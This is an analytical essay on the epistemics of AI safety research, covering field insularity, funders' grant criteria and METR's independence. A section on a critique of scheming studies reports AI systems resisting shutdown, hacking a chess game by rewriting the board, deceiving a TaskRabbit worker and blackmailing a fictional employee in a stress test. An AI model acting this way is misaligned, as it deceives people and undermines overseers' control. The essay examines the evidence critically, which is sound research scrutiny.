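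This is a plausible account of how insularity develops, but the ethnography did not examine other research communities in depth. Physicists also recruit students, share assumptions and read one another's preprints. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or just young and small. The ethnographers also had commitments. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, their work appeared in a journal issue whose editors believed that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can publish in mainstream computer science.

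When someone shared the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments, which addressed its readability, formatting and authorship but not its argument. Although this is only one anecdote, it illustrates how easily members of a forum can overlook criticism from outside.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighboring field that focuses on present harms such as discrimination. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. For the collaboration network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

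The study found that 83.1 percent of links joined two authors from the same field. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' figures. These percentages imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 51 links in 100 would have joined authors from the same field.

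The divide is therefore real, but the method may exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the authors in the network as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields. The percentages add up as if every author belonged to one side or the other, which suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving out the mixed authors would remove many of the people who connect the two fields.

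To see who connects the two groups, Roytburg and Miller also found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected people. They then repeated the count after removing some of those people, and compared the results with two kinds of random network. One kept the links but shuffled the authors' safety and ethics labels. The other rewired the links but kept each author's number of co-authors.

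| Share of chains running through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, after removing 50 authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller took the first row as a sign that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few brokers, and the drop to zero as a sign that this contact is fragile. The random networks support only a weaker conclusion. With shuffled labels, the top 1 percent still carried 52.9 percent of the chains, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their field. The shares also fell to zero in both random networks. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five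 links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent expected under random labels, which is better evidence of a barrier.

The study covers only conference proceedings. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly for lack of peer review, and did not collect forum posts, so a nonprofit that publishes only on LessWrong does not appear in the data. These figures may understate the isolation of the part of AI safety that people most often call insular.

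In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included some of that missing work. They took 1,775 AI ethics papers from that field's two large conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing collection of reviewed papers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engaged with the other field and one for how well it combined the two.

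Of the papers, 95.4 percent were classed as "disengagement". The other 163 fell into three groups: 72 in which safety and ethics coexisted without much contact, 59 that tried to bridge the two fields, and 32 that attacked the other field. Safety papers were more likely than ethics papers to try to bridge the fields, and ethics papers were more likely to attack.

The 95.4 percent figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. A paper about making image classifiers more robust, for example, may have no reason to discuss ethics. Interpreting the figure would require knowing how often researchers in other pairs of neighboring fields discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh limited their conclusions to the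 problems the papers address, and wrote that studying the divide between the communities would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The 32 technical researchers in the survey tended to collaborate across disciplines less than the others and to place less value on research with human subjects. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably missed the researchers least interested in other disciplines. About 71 percent of respondents worked in academia, so the survey is weak evidence about independent nonprofits.

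These studies show that safety researchers mostly work with one another, which gives them fewer chances to hear that another field has already solved a problem or rejected a method. They do not show that anyone assessed an organization wrongly. Researchers who have never written together may still review each other's work harshly or kindly, and regular co-authors may be each other's best critics. A direct test would have insiders and outsiders rate the same safety papers with the authors' names removed, and later check whose ratings better predicted which results held up.

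### The comparison with ape-language research

The most detailed criticism of safety research as science concerns "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared the early research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They accepted that AI systems might scheme and even threaten humanity, and wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

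The ape research began with Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who raised a chimpanzee named Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as an original combination of words. Researchers recorded impressive moments like this one but did not work out how often such combinations would appear by chance.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and analyzed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace published his negative results, and funders withdrew from the whole field.

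Summerfield and colleagues found four similar weaknesses in the scheming papers: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretation. In the best-known anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit that it was blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People retelling the story often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

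Summerfield and colleagues illustrated the problem with controls using experiments in which a model avoids being shut down. A typical experiment tells the model both to finish a task and to let itself be turned off, and counts how often it keeps going. They suggested comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model resists shutdown in 8 percent of trials and recommends the wrong dessert in 7 percent. Most of the apparent resistance would then be ordinary confusion over contradictory instructions. If the dessert figure were 1 percent, the shutdown result would be much more worrying.

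In a paper on chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of its games against a strong chess program, and Summerfield and colleagues agreed that this counted as hacking. But the paper's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a model that plays badly makes unexpected moves too.

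As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discussed as evidence for scheming had been formally peer reviewed. Reviewers routinely ask for control conditions and narrower definitions, so review would probably have improved several of these papers. Summerfield and colleagues also posted their critique as a preprint, and review might have helped it too. They report in one place that models mentioned using a hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases, and in another that models failed to mention it in about 20 to 30 percent. Those are very different results, although the slip doesn't affect their argument.

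They also wrote that most of the papers came from a "small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They saw a risk of groupthink and of researchers over-interpreting behavior that matched their fears. They did not count the authors or measure the overlap. If they are right, ten papers that agree may amount to far fewer than ten independent results.

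The claim got some support from the most detailed reply, which came from a researcher who had helped write four of the papers. This researcher welcomed the critique and largely accepted the points about anecdotes, controls and unclear definitions, but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose:

- To find out how likely a model is to misbehave, controls are essential, because a researcher can get almost any behavior by asking for it.
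- To find out whether a model is capable of some sophisticated deception, one clear demonstration may be enough, provided that chance could not have produced it.
- To test a claim such as "this model always follows its rules", a single violation is a refutation, so a control adds little.

Critics attacked an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee, because the researchers had closed off the model's other options. A researcher on the team replied that the experiment was a stress test and that the team had stated this prominently rather than in an appendix. A stress test can legitimately use an extreme scenario. But readers often want to know how likely blackmail is in ordinary use, and a stress test cannot measure that, however clearly the researchers describe it.

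The two sides disagreed most about language. Summerfield and colleagues objected to statements that a model "knows" it is being tested or is "pretending" to obey. They compared a model to an actor, whose behavior on stage reveals little about the actor's own wishes. The researcher accepted the comparison but defended such language, arguing that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, and if that character has goals and beliefs, people need words for them. A commenter added that deception can't be defined without mentioning beliefs, because it means trying to make someone believe what one does not believe oneself. That seems right, but researchers must still show that a model has the relevant belief, and the commenter agreed that experiments to establish this are hard to design.

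The researcher also suggested that the early ape research may have been closer to right than Summerfield and colleagues allowed, which would make the comparison less damning. Even by their account, an insider exposed the problem. Terrace had wanted the project to succeed, and he changed his mind because he had complete records. Summerfield and colleagues praised safety researchers for releasing code and data, which others can use to re-examine the work. Their critique covers papers available by July 2025 and does not address later experiments on more capable models.

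### The House committee's letter

Members of the US House Science Committee from both parties had raised concerns about the quality of safety research earlier, in a December 2023 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, a federal agency, was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would fund outside research. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST planned to partner with the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to technology billionaires and effective altruism, and that the members criticized NIST for not announcing a competition for the grants.

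According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2023), they also wrote that findings in AI safety are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revising work in response to expert criticism. They said researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. They asked NIST for a briefing and asked it to hold recipients of its funding to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

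The point about revision fits what Summerfield and colleagues later found in the scheming papers. The charge of self-reference is harder to confirm, because it concerns whose work researchers cite and build on, and Roytburg and Miller deliberately studied co-authorship instead of citations. One could test it by counting the share of references in safety papers that go to other safety papers, then comparing that with the equivalent share in a field of similar size. The passages that the members released contain no such count.

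A NIST spokesperson said in the same news story that the agency was exploring a competitive process and that "no decisions have been made". The spokesperson answered the complaint about grants but not the one about research quality, and did not say whether NIST officials had told committee staff in November that they planned to work with RAND.

The letter did influence the debate. In February 2024, Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, cited it in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* to support the view that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. The institute wanted NIST to build agreement on methods that were empirically sound and protected people's rights. Its submission repeated the committee's judgement, so it is not independent evidence about the research.

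### A proposed code for alignment research

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a set of rules that would make safety research easier for outsiders to check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research tries to show what a system can do, while safety research must show what it will not do, even under attack. The second kind of claim needs stronger evidence, because a system that behaves well in 999 tests out of 1,000 may still be dangerous. The proposed code has eight principles:

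| Principle | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Release code, data and test procedures, or list what they are withholding and why |
| Full reporting | Report failures along with successes, and name all funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to measured evidence |
| Independent verification | Have a separate team replicate the main claim or try to break it |
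| Care of data and models | Keep permanent, numbered versions that others can cite |
| Organized skepticism | Publish the results of structured attempts to find flaws |
| Uncertainty | List assumptions, known gaps and ways the result could fail |
| Decision relevance | Explain what the result does and does not imply for people who rely on it |

The requirements grow with the importance of the claim. Someone posting an early idea on LessWrong would only need to label speculation, briefly list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A nonprofit that claimed its method reduced the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures would need an independent replication or a hostile test by others. The full code would apply to research that people use to justify releasing a model or making policy. None of this requires a journal, so researchers could still publish early work quickly on forums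 and as preprints.

Some safety results could help people misuse AI, and companies have trade secrets. The code would therefore let researchers remove sensitive details, share them only with vetted outsiders or delay their release. A committee including at least one person unaffiliated with the study would approve each restriction, and its members would sign a public record of the decision. Currently, an organization can keep research private without telling anyone.

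Navaie checked for some of these practices in a pilot of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantially, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so small a sample, the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not code any mainstream AI papers for comparison, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse. Navaie notes that replications are uncommon in AI generally.

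A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle and had more mixed results. For independent verification, the average was 0.75 for the four papers on training models with human preferences, 0 for the two on safety testing, and 1 for each of the remaining two. Navaie described these scores as near zero in every group, but they total 5 points out of a possible 16, which is low but not near zero. Full reporting and uncertainty scored zero in every group. A second person scored three of the papers and mostly agreed with the first scores.

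An organization that adopted the code alone would pay for documentation and hostile tests while its competitors did not. Navaie suggests that conferences could require compliance for acceptance, regulators could build it into their rules, and funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025, so it would have set aside between $18 million and $35 million, though some of that total went to security and training. Because researchers might comply only superficially, the code includes random checks and a lottery to select important claims for independent testing. Navaie presents all of this as a proposal that nobody has yet shown to improve research.

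The code would help most with the problems that Summerfield and colleagues found, such as selective anecdotes and claims stronger than the evidence. It would do less about insularity, because a "separate team" that had no part in a study can still share its authors' funder, office and friends. Researchers at one Berkeley nonprofit could satisfy the rule by replicating the work of former colleagues at another. Readers would at least learn about the shared funder from the required disclosures. A stricter rule could require the replicating team to have a different main funder, but Coefficient funds so much of the field that this would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

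## A rejected applicant's audit of five funders, 2025

Navaie's code would require researchers to set out the evidence for their claims. A year before he proposed it, Jason Green-Lowe asked AI safety's funders to do something similar for their grants. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and had a direct stake, because the funders he examined had declined to support CAIP, which was running out of money.

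CAIP did policy advocacy, not technical research. It lobbied the US Congress for a law that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a government office block any system whose audit was inadequate. It began in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. By May 2025 it had an annual budget of about $1.6 million and only $150,000 in the bank, and it stopped operating soon afterwards.

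Green-Lowe made his case in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts that opened with an appeal for donations. The last two posts examined Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the LTFF and SFF. SFF had previously supported CAIP. He sent all five funders a draft a week before publication, and several corrected factual errors.

He also had an intellectual stake, having spent five years running grant competitions with the kind of written scoring rules he now recommended to AI safety funders. He had also benefited from the informality he criticized, when several donors wrote CAIP six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour video call.

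### The census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe reviewed the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of people who seemed to work on AI safety grants at the five funders. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker outside effective altruism. Six people had held other jobs at ordinary charities. One of them had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which probably meant raising money rather than making grants.

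He thought this mattered because AI safety grantmakers had mostly learned their methods from one another and, unlike malaria funders, got too little feedback to tell whether they worked.

He also compared the grantmakers' experience in politics with their experience in research:

| Group | People | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
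| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives almost four researchers for every political expert, but the ratio depends heavily on how the five close calls are classified. It would be 2.2 if all five counted only as political experts and 8.6 if they counted only as researchers. Some of the five seem to have been vacancies that Longview had not yet filled. Green-Lowe also put recent graduates in the research group, reasoning that universities had shaped most of their experience.

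The finding about grantmaking experience is more solid, because a single counterexample would refute it and Green-Lowe had invited the funders to supply one. Still, LinkedIn profiles can be incomplete, and he left out both SFF's anonymous recommenders and the funders' staff who worked on other causes. One of those staff, a nuclear security specialist at Longview, had run grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years and could presumably have advised colleagues.

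Green-Lowe inferred that grantmakers with research backgrounds favored research. That is plausible, but the census can't establish it, and funders had other reasons to be cautious about CAIP. Donations to lobbying groups like CAIP are not tax-deductible in the US, and many foundations cannot make them. Clumsy lobbying could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. But *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that Open Philanthropy made large grants to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, including for its lobbying arm.

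### What the funders told CAIP

Green-Lowe published the funders' replies or described them:

| Funder | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIP's policy ideas were good, but its "political aptitudes" were in doubt and its lobbying record was not strong enough |
| Longview | CAIP was doing good work, but Longview knew of more promising policy groups than its donors could fund |
| Macroscopic | No reason, only that it had consulted its advisors |
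| LTFF | A form letter in March 2024, then differing comments from individual managers |
| SFF | Anonymous comments, including that other policy groups were better |

In these replies, no funder gave CAIP a score, named a benchmark it had missed, or said how much weight each consideration carried. Open Philanthropy mentioned an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups but did not define it. Green-Lowe still did not know how many meetings with congressional staff or changes to bills Open Philanthropy would have expected for $2 million.

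Open Philanthropy did have published criteria for AI governance grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six: the applicant's theory of change (how the work is supposed to reduce risk), track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It assigns them no points or weights and says that staff evaluate applications "holistically". Green-Lowe could connect Open Philanthropy's email to at most three of the six criteria. But the request was mainly for research, policy development and training, so its criteria may not have suited a lobbying group.

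The comments from the LTFF's managers were hard to act on. One manager had worked at CAIP and repeatedly offered to write up some objections, but never did. Another did not know enough about CAIP to have a strong opinion. A third worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that wipes out humanity, and might give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had openly discussed the risk of extinction, but got no direct response.

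An SFF recommender candidly admitted that they were not a Washington insider and were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". A recommender with hundreds of applications has to defer to someone, but CAIP could not tell who the advisors were, whether they worked for its competitors, or what they had said.

Other applicants had similar complaints. Apart Research, a safety research group, wrote that it had missed the chance to respond to Open Philanthropy's doubts. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks over a communications project and was then turned down without a detailed explanation.

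A funder that sends a vague rejection letter may still have had specific reasons for its decision. The LTFF scored applications internally, and Open Philanthropy had described in 2016 how its staff wrote internal cases for the grants they recommended. Funders may also leave out their real reasons to spare an applicant's feelings or protect someone who spoke in confidence. Tristan Williams, who had worked at CAIP, later heard from several people familiar with the funders that CAIP's own failings had mattered more than he had thought. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early after disagreements about direction.

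If those were the main reasons, the funders may have judged CAIP more carefully than Green-Lowe believed. They still gave him no chance to dispute the reasons or fix the problems. Green-Lowe wrote that he would probably have accepted the verdict if a funder had told him, for example, whom CAIP had offended.

### How a written rubric would work

Green-Lowe wanted funders to adopt a written rubric, a list of criteria with a number of points for each. His proposal has five steps:

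1. The funder publishes its goal, budget and timetable.
2. It publishes the criteria, the points available for each and what an applicant must do to earn them.
3. Independent judges score each application, and the funder averages their scores.
4. The funder ranks the applications and tells applicants how they scored.
5. If it wants to depart from the ranking, it writes down why.

Green-Lowe thought funders should ignore a total score they believed was wrong, as long as they had first calculated it and explained the exception.

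His model was HomeBase, an organization that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western US. A program that moved homeless people into apartments could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance, 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised and 2 for helping clients raise their incomes. If each score is proportional, a program that enrolled 60 percent of its clients, provided 45 of 50 promised apartments and raised the incomes of half its clients would get 1.8, 7.2 and 1 point, or 10 out of 13. HomeBase wrote detailed descriptions of the qualities it could not measure and had a panel of independent judges decide which descriptions an applicant met. It then published the scores.

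A judge who wanted to help a friend under this system would have to misreport the number of apartments. Green-Lowe argued that most people who work for charities would find such an explicit lie distasteful, but might not notice being generous in an overall impression. That seems right for apartments but less convincing for a criterion like "strategic judgment", where a judge can give a friend an extra point without saying anything false.

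Rubrics would also help applicants plan. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have redirected CAIP's work, or might not have built CAIP, which would have saved donors about $2 million. Rubrics would help in this way even if they failed to identify the work that best reduces risk, because an applicant who thinks the criteria are foolish can still save time by not applying.

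The cost seems manageable for a large funder. Green-Lowe put Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants at more than $100 million a year and calculated that half a percent of that would pay for a couple of employees to design and explain rubrics. Scores are also much quicker to write than essays. In an old post on its website, Coefficient Giving reported that two blog posts explaining why it funded AI safety had taken one person more than 70 hours.

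The evidence that rubrics lead to better grants is thin. Green-Lowe linked to rubrics from several foundations, which is enough to rebut an LTFF manager who told him that no functional fund in the world has formal criteria. But the foundation staff he quoted mostly recommended explaining goals to applicants and agreeing on what to measure, which a funder can do without a points system. HomeBase used its system because federal law required it. Green-Lowe did not compare the results of grants chosen by rubric with those of grants chosen by judgment.

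### Would applicants game the targets?

One grantmaker objected to published targets, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to do well on it. If a funder counted meetings with Congress, advocates could book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff.

Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total reasonably approximated what it wanted. He pointed out that restaurants know the food inspector's checklist, and that their easiest way to pass is to wash the dishes. He also thought that few applicants for a million-dollar grant would find it worth their time to game a five-page rubric, especially if the funder could overrule the result.

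Scoring quality brings back the judgment the rubric was supposed to limit, because the score then depends on someone's opinion of what each kind of meeting is worth. Suppose a group can hold either 20 meetings with senior committee staff or 80 with interns. At one point per meeting, the intern meetings score higher, 80 to 20. If judges decide that a senior meeting is worth five ordinary ones, the senior meetings score higher, 100 to 80, but if they decide on three, the intern meetings do, 80 to 60.

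Clean dishes and occupied beds are also close to what inspectors and shelters are trying to achieve, while a meeting with a congressional aide is a long way from preventing an AI catastrophe. Green-Lowe's argument about malaria counts against him here, because if funders get too little feedback to learn which grants worked, they also get too little to learn whether their rubric rewards the right things.

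His suggested measures for advocacy groups were meetings, events, press coverage, endorsements cited by congressional offices and edits to bills. These measures would probably have favored CAIP, which had already reported 406 meetings, 20 events, 46 press appearances and three cases in which an office accepted its edits. The edits are the most impressive of these, although none of the bills passed. If CAIP spent $2 million in total, it spent about $4,900 per meeting, but it is hard to judge whether that is good value without figures for other groups.

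Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason not to rely on a few simple counts, but a weaker reason to keep all criteria secret. Applicants who don't know the criteria can still try to please the grantmaker, and those who know the grantmaker socially will be better at guessing how.

### Estimates, differing principles and long shots

The LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP once thought that funders should estimate how many micro-dooms each project would avert, but by 2025 had concluded that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses. Green-Lowe replied that even a poor estimate would probably be more accurate than a judgment without numbers, and that funders should at least be able to compare orders of magnitude.

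He added that grantmakers who could not estimate a project's value within a factor of ten knew too little to choose between projects and should fund every plausible one in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. This doesn't follow, because someone who cannot make that estimate will also struggle to show that advocacy is more effective than research. Grantmakers can also rank two similar groups without such an estimate.

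Another LTFF manager gave a different reason for not having common criteria, saying that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. A shared rubric could make them all reject the same unusual projects. Green-Lowe proposed that each manager publish their own criteria, so that applicants would not have to piece them together from old forum comments. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which grew out of the LTFF, took the simpler approach of publishing shared criteria. In *Our grantmaking process*, it acknowledges that its managers disagree about the dangers of AI, but lists factors that they all broadly care about, such as a clear theory of change. It is also willing to fund a project with a vaguer case if the managers think the project is good enough. Agreeing on how to weight the factors would be harder.

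Open Philanthropy had a more basic objection to formal justification. In 2016 it worried that staff would avoid a promising grant if the case for it was too complex to explain to the public, so it had them recommend grants internally before other staff wrote the public version. Coefficient Giving still follows the hits-based approach Karnofsky described, but a rubric that rewards measurable results would tend to favor low-risk projects over long shots. Green-Lowe's written exceptions would partly solve this, and staff would not have to persuade the public because the exceptions could stay internal. But the rubric would be little help in choosing grants if most of the best ones were exceptions.

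### Whose judgment the rubric would record

Green-Lowe thought grantmakers shared a preference for research. If they also wrote the rubric, they might build the preference into its weights. In this invented example, judges score a research group and an advocacy group from 0 to 10:

| Criterion | Research group | Advocacy group | Weight chosen by researchers | Weight chosen by advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
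| Written analysis | 9 | 5 | 60% | 20% |
| Work with lawmakers | 3 | 8 | 20% | 60% |
| Financial management | 7 | 7 | 20% | 20% |

The research group wins 7.4 to 6.0 with the researchers' weights but loses 7.2 to 5.0 with the advocates' weights. This can happen without anyone favoring a friend or misreading an application. Adding more independent judges would not change it, because the judges supply only the scores, not the weights.

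A rubric written by insiders would therefore record their shared bias, not correct it. It could still reduce other biases, such as when a grantmaker likes an applicant personally or applies standards inconsistently. Publishing the weights would also let outsiders see and challenge the shared bias. Green-Lowe, for example, criticized Ability Central, a foundation that funds disability projects, for awarding five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project was needed. He could make that criticism only because the foundation had published its rubric. Getting the weights changed would be harder, since a rejected applicant has little power over a funder.

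That is why Green-Lowe also asked funders to hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten grantmakers from mainstream philanthropy. He thought outside advisors would not be enough, because staff could ignore them without consequences but might face some for disagreeing with a manager or a friend.

### Replies and later practice

The funders' corrections to Green-Lowe's drafts did not change his main conclusions. One grant manager warned that public complaints about grantmakers' qualifications could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Oliver Habryka replied that few competent people wanted to make grants full time. He said part-timers took almost as long to assess and tended to leave sooner, and that people's worries about self-dealing made it hard to pay competitive salaries. Green-Lowe suggested hiring mainstream grantmakers to check budgets, staffing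 and performance targets, with part-time advisors for the technical questions.

Open Philanthropy had already hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund CAIP, and Longview had advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. Green-Lowe welcomed both moves but thought they were too small and came too late.

None of the five funders appears to have adopted a public rubric with points and weights since then. In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call, whose criteria were still unweighted, so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field and people to fill them. This may well produce better projects than waiting for applications. But it also removes a way for strangers to apply, and a funder searching for people itself is likely to start with those it has heard of.

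Grantmakers are still in short supply. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that there is no well-developed route into the job and that candidates need at least a basic understanding of AI safety, though expertise in other relevant areas can compensate for a weaker background in it. That leaves some room for the outsiders Green-Lowe wanted. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026), someone is developing a course on AI safety grantmaking and recruiting current grantmakers to help write it. The same post lists how strongly former colleagues endorse an applicant among the questions to ask, but an applicant from outside the field may have excellent references from people the grantmaker has never met.

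## METR and the test of an evaluator's independence

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI companies' models and reviews the companies' safety claims. Its reports are useful only if governments and the public believe them. Much of its evidence is confidential, so readers often can't check its conclusions and must decide whether to trust the people who reached them.

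That trust became more important in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as its employees. About eight weeks later, shortly before Anthropic's IPO, METR published a long assessment of the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group", but critics dispute its independence.

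### METR's origins, money and friendships

METR began as ARC Evals, a project that Beth Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, it became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Barnes had earlier worked at OpenAI and signed an agreement not to disparage it, though OpenAI later told her informally that it would release her from it. She thought the agreement had probably affected her somewhat, mainly because she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information. An evaluator needs that trust even if it has signed no such agreement, because the companies decide who gets access.

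METR relies on donations and has taken no money from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Few AI safety groups have such a broad set of donors. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million.

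The ban covers employees but not investors. METR accepts money that SFF recommends, and SFF's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first major funding round. METR also accepts money from Longview's pooled funds, and if an Anthropic employee gave to one of those funds, it's unclear whether that would count as a donation to METR. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so readers can't work out how much of its budget comes from people with stakes in AI companies.

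The companies do give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. METR calls the quantity "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It doesn't give their dollar value in its account of its funding.

Other ties are social. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosted some AI company staff.

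METR has an intellectual stake too. In 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's, and it now judges whether Anthropic's models have crossed the thresholds in that company's policy. METR knows these policies well because it helped develop the idea, but for the same reason it may want them to look workable.

### The reasonable-outsider test

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test METR's policy gives its staff. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on an assessment, and what those people contributed. Then they ask whether a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it.

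This is a good test because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a tie changed a conclusion. It also counts small ties together, so five minor friendships can add up to a serious problem. And it considers what each person contributed, so a conflicted employee who proofread the text matters less than one who wrote the conclusions.

The test's main weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine how an outsider would react. They know their colleagues and may consider them honest. People who have friends at AI companies may also find such friendships unremarkable, while an outsider such as an accountant might react very differently.

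METR could ask outsiders instead. It might give 400 people the same assessment, show half of them the list of conflicts, and compare how many in each half trust the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent trusted it without the list. If 68 percent trusted it with the list, the conflicts would hardly matter, but if only 45 percent did, METR should probably have taken someone off the project. The survey would avoid relying on METR employees' judgment, though respondents may overreact to a list of conflicts.

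As worded, the test also covers only the staff who worked on the assessment. Free tokens and the hope of future access affect the whole organization, so they would remain even if METR picked a team with no personal ties.

### METR's autumn reports on Anthropic

METR published seven pieces of work on Anthropic between March and November 2026. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. On November 5 came METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms were quite different:

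| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| Redactions made | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
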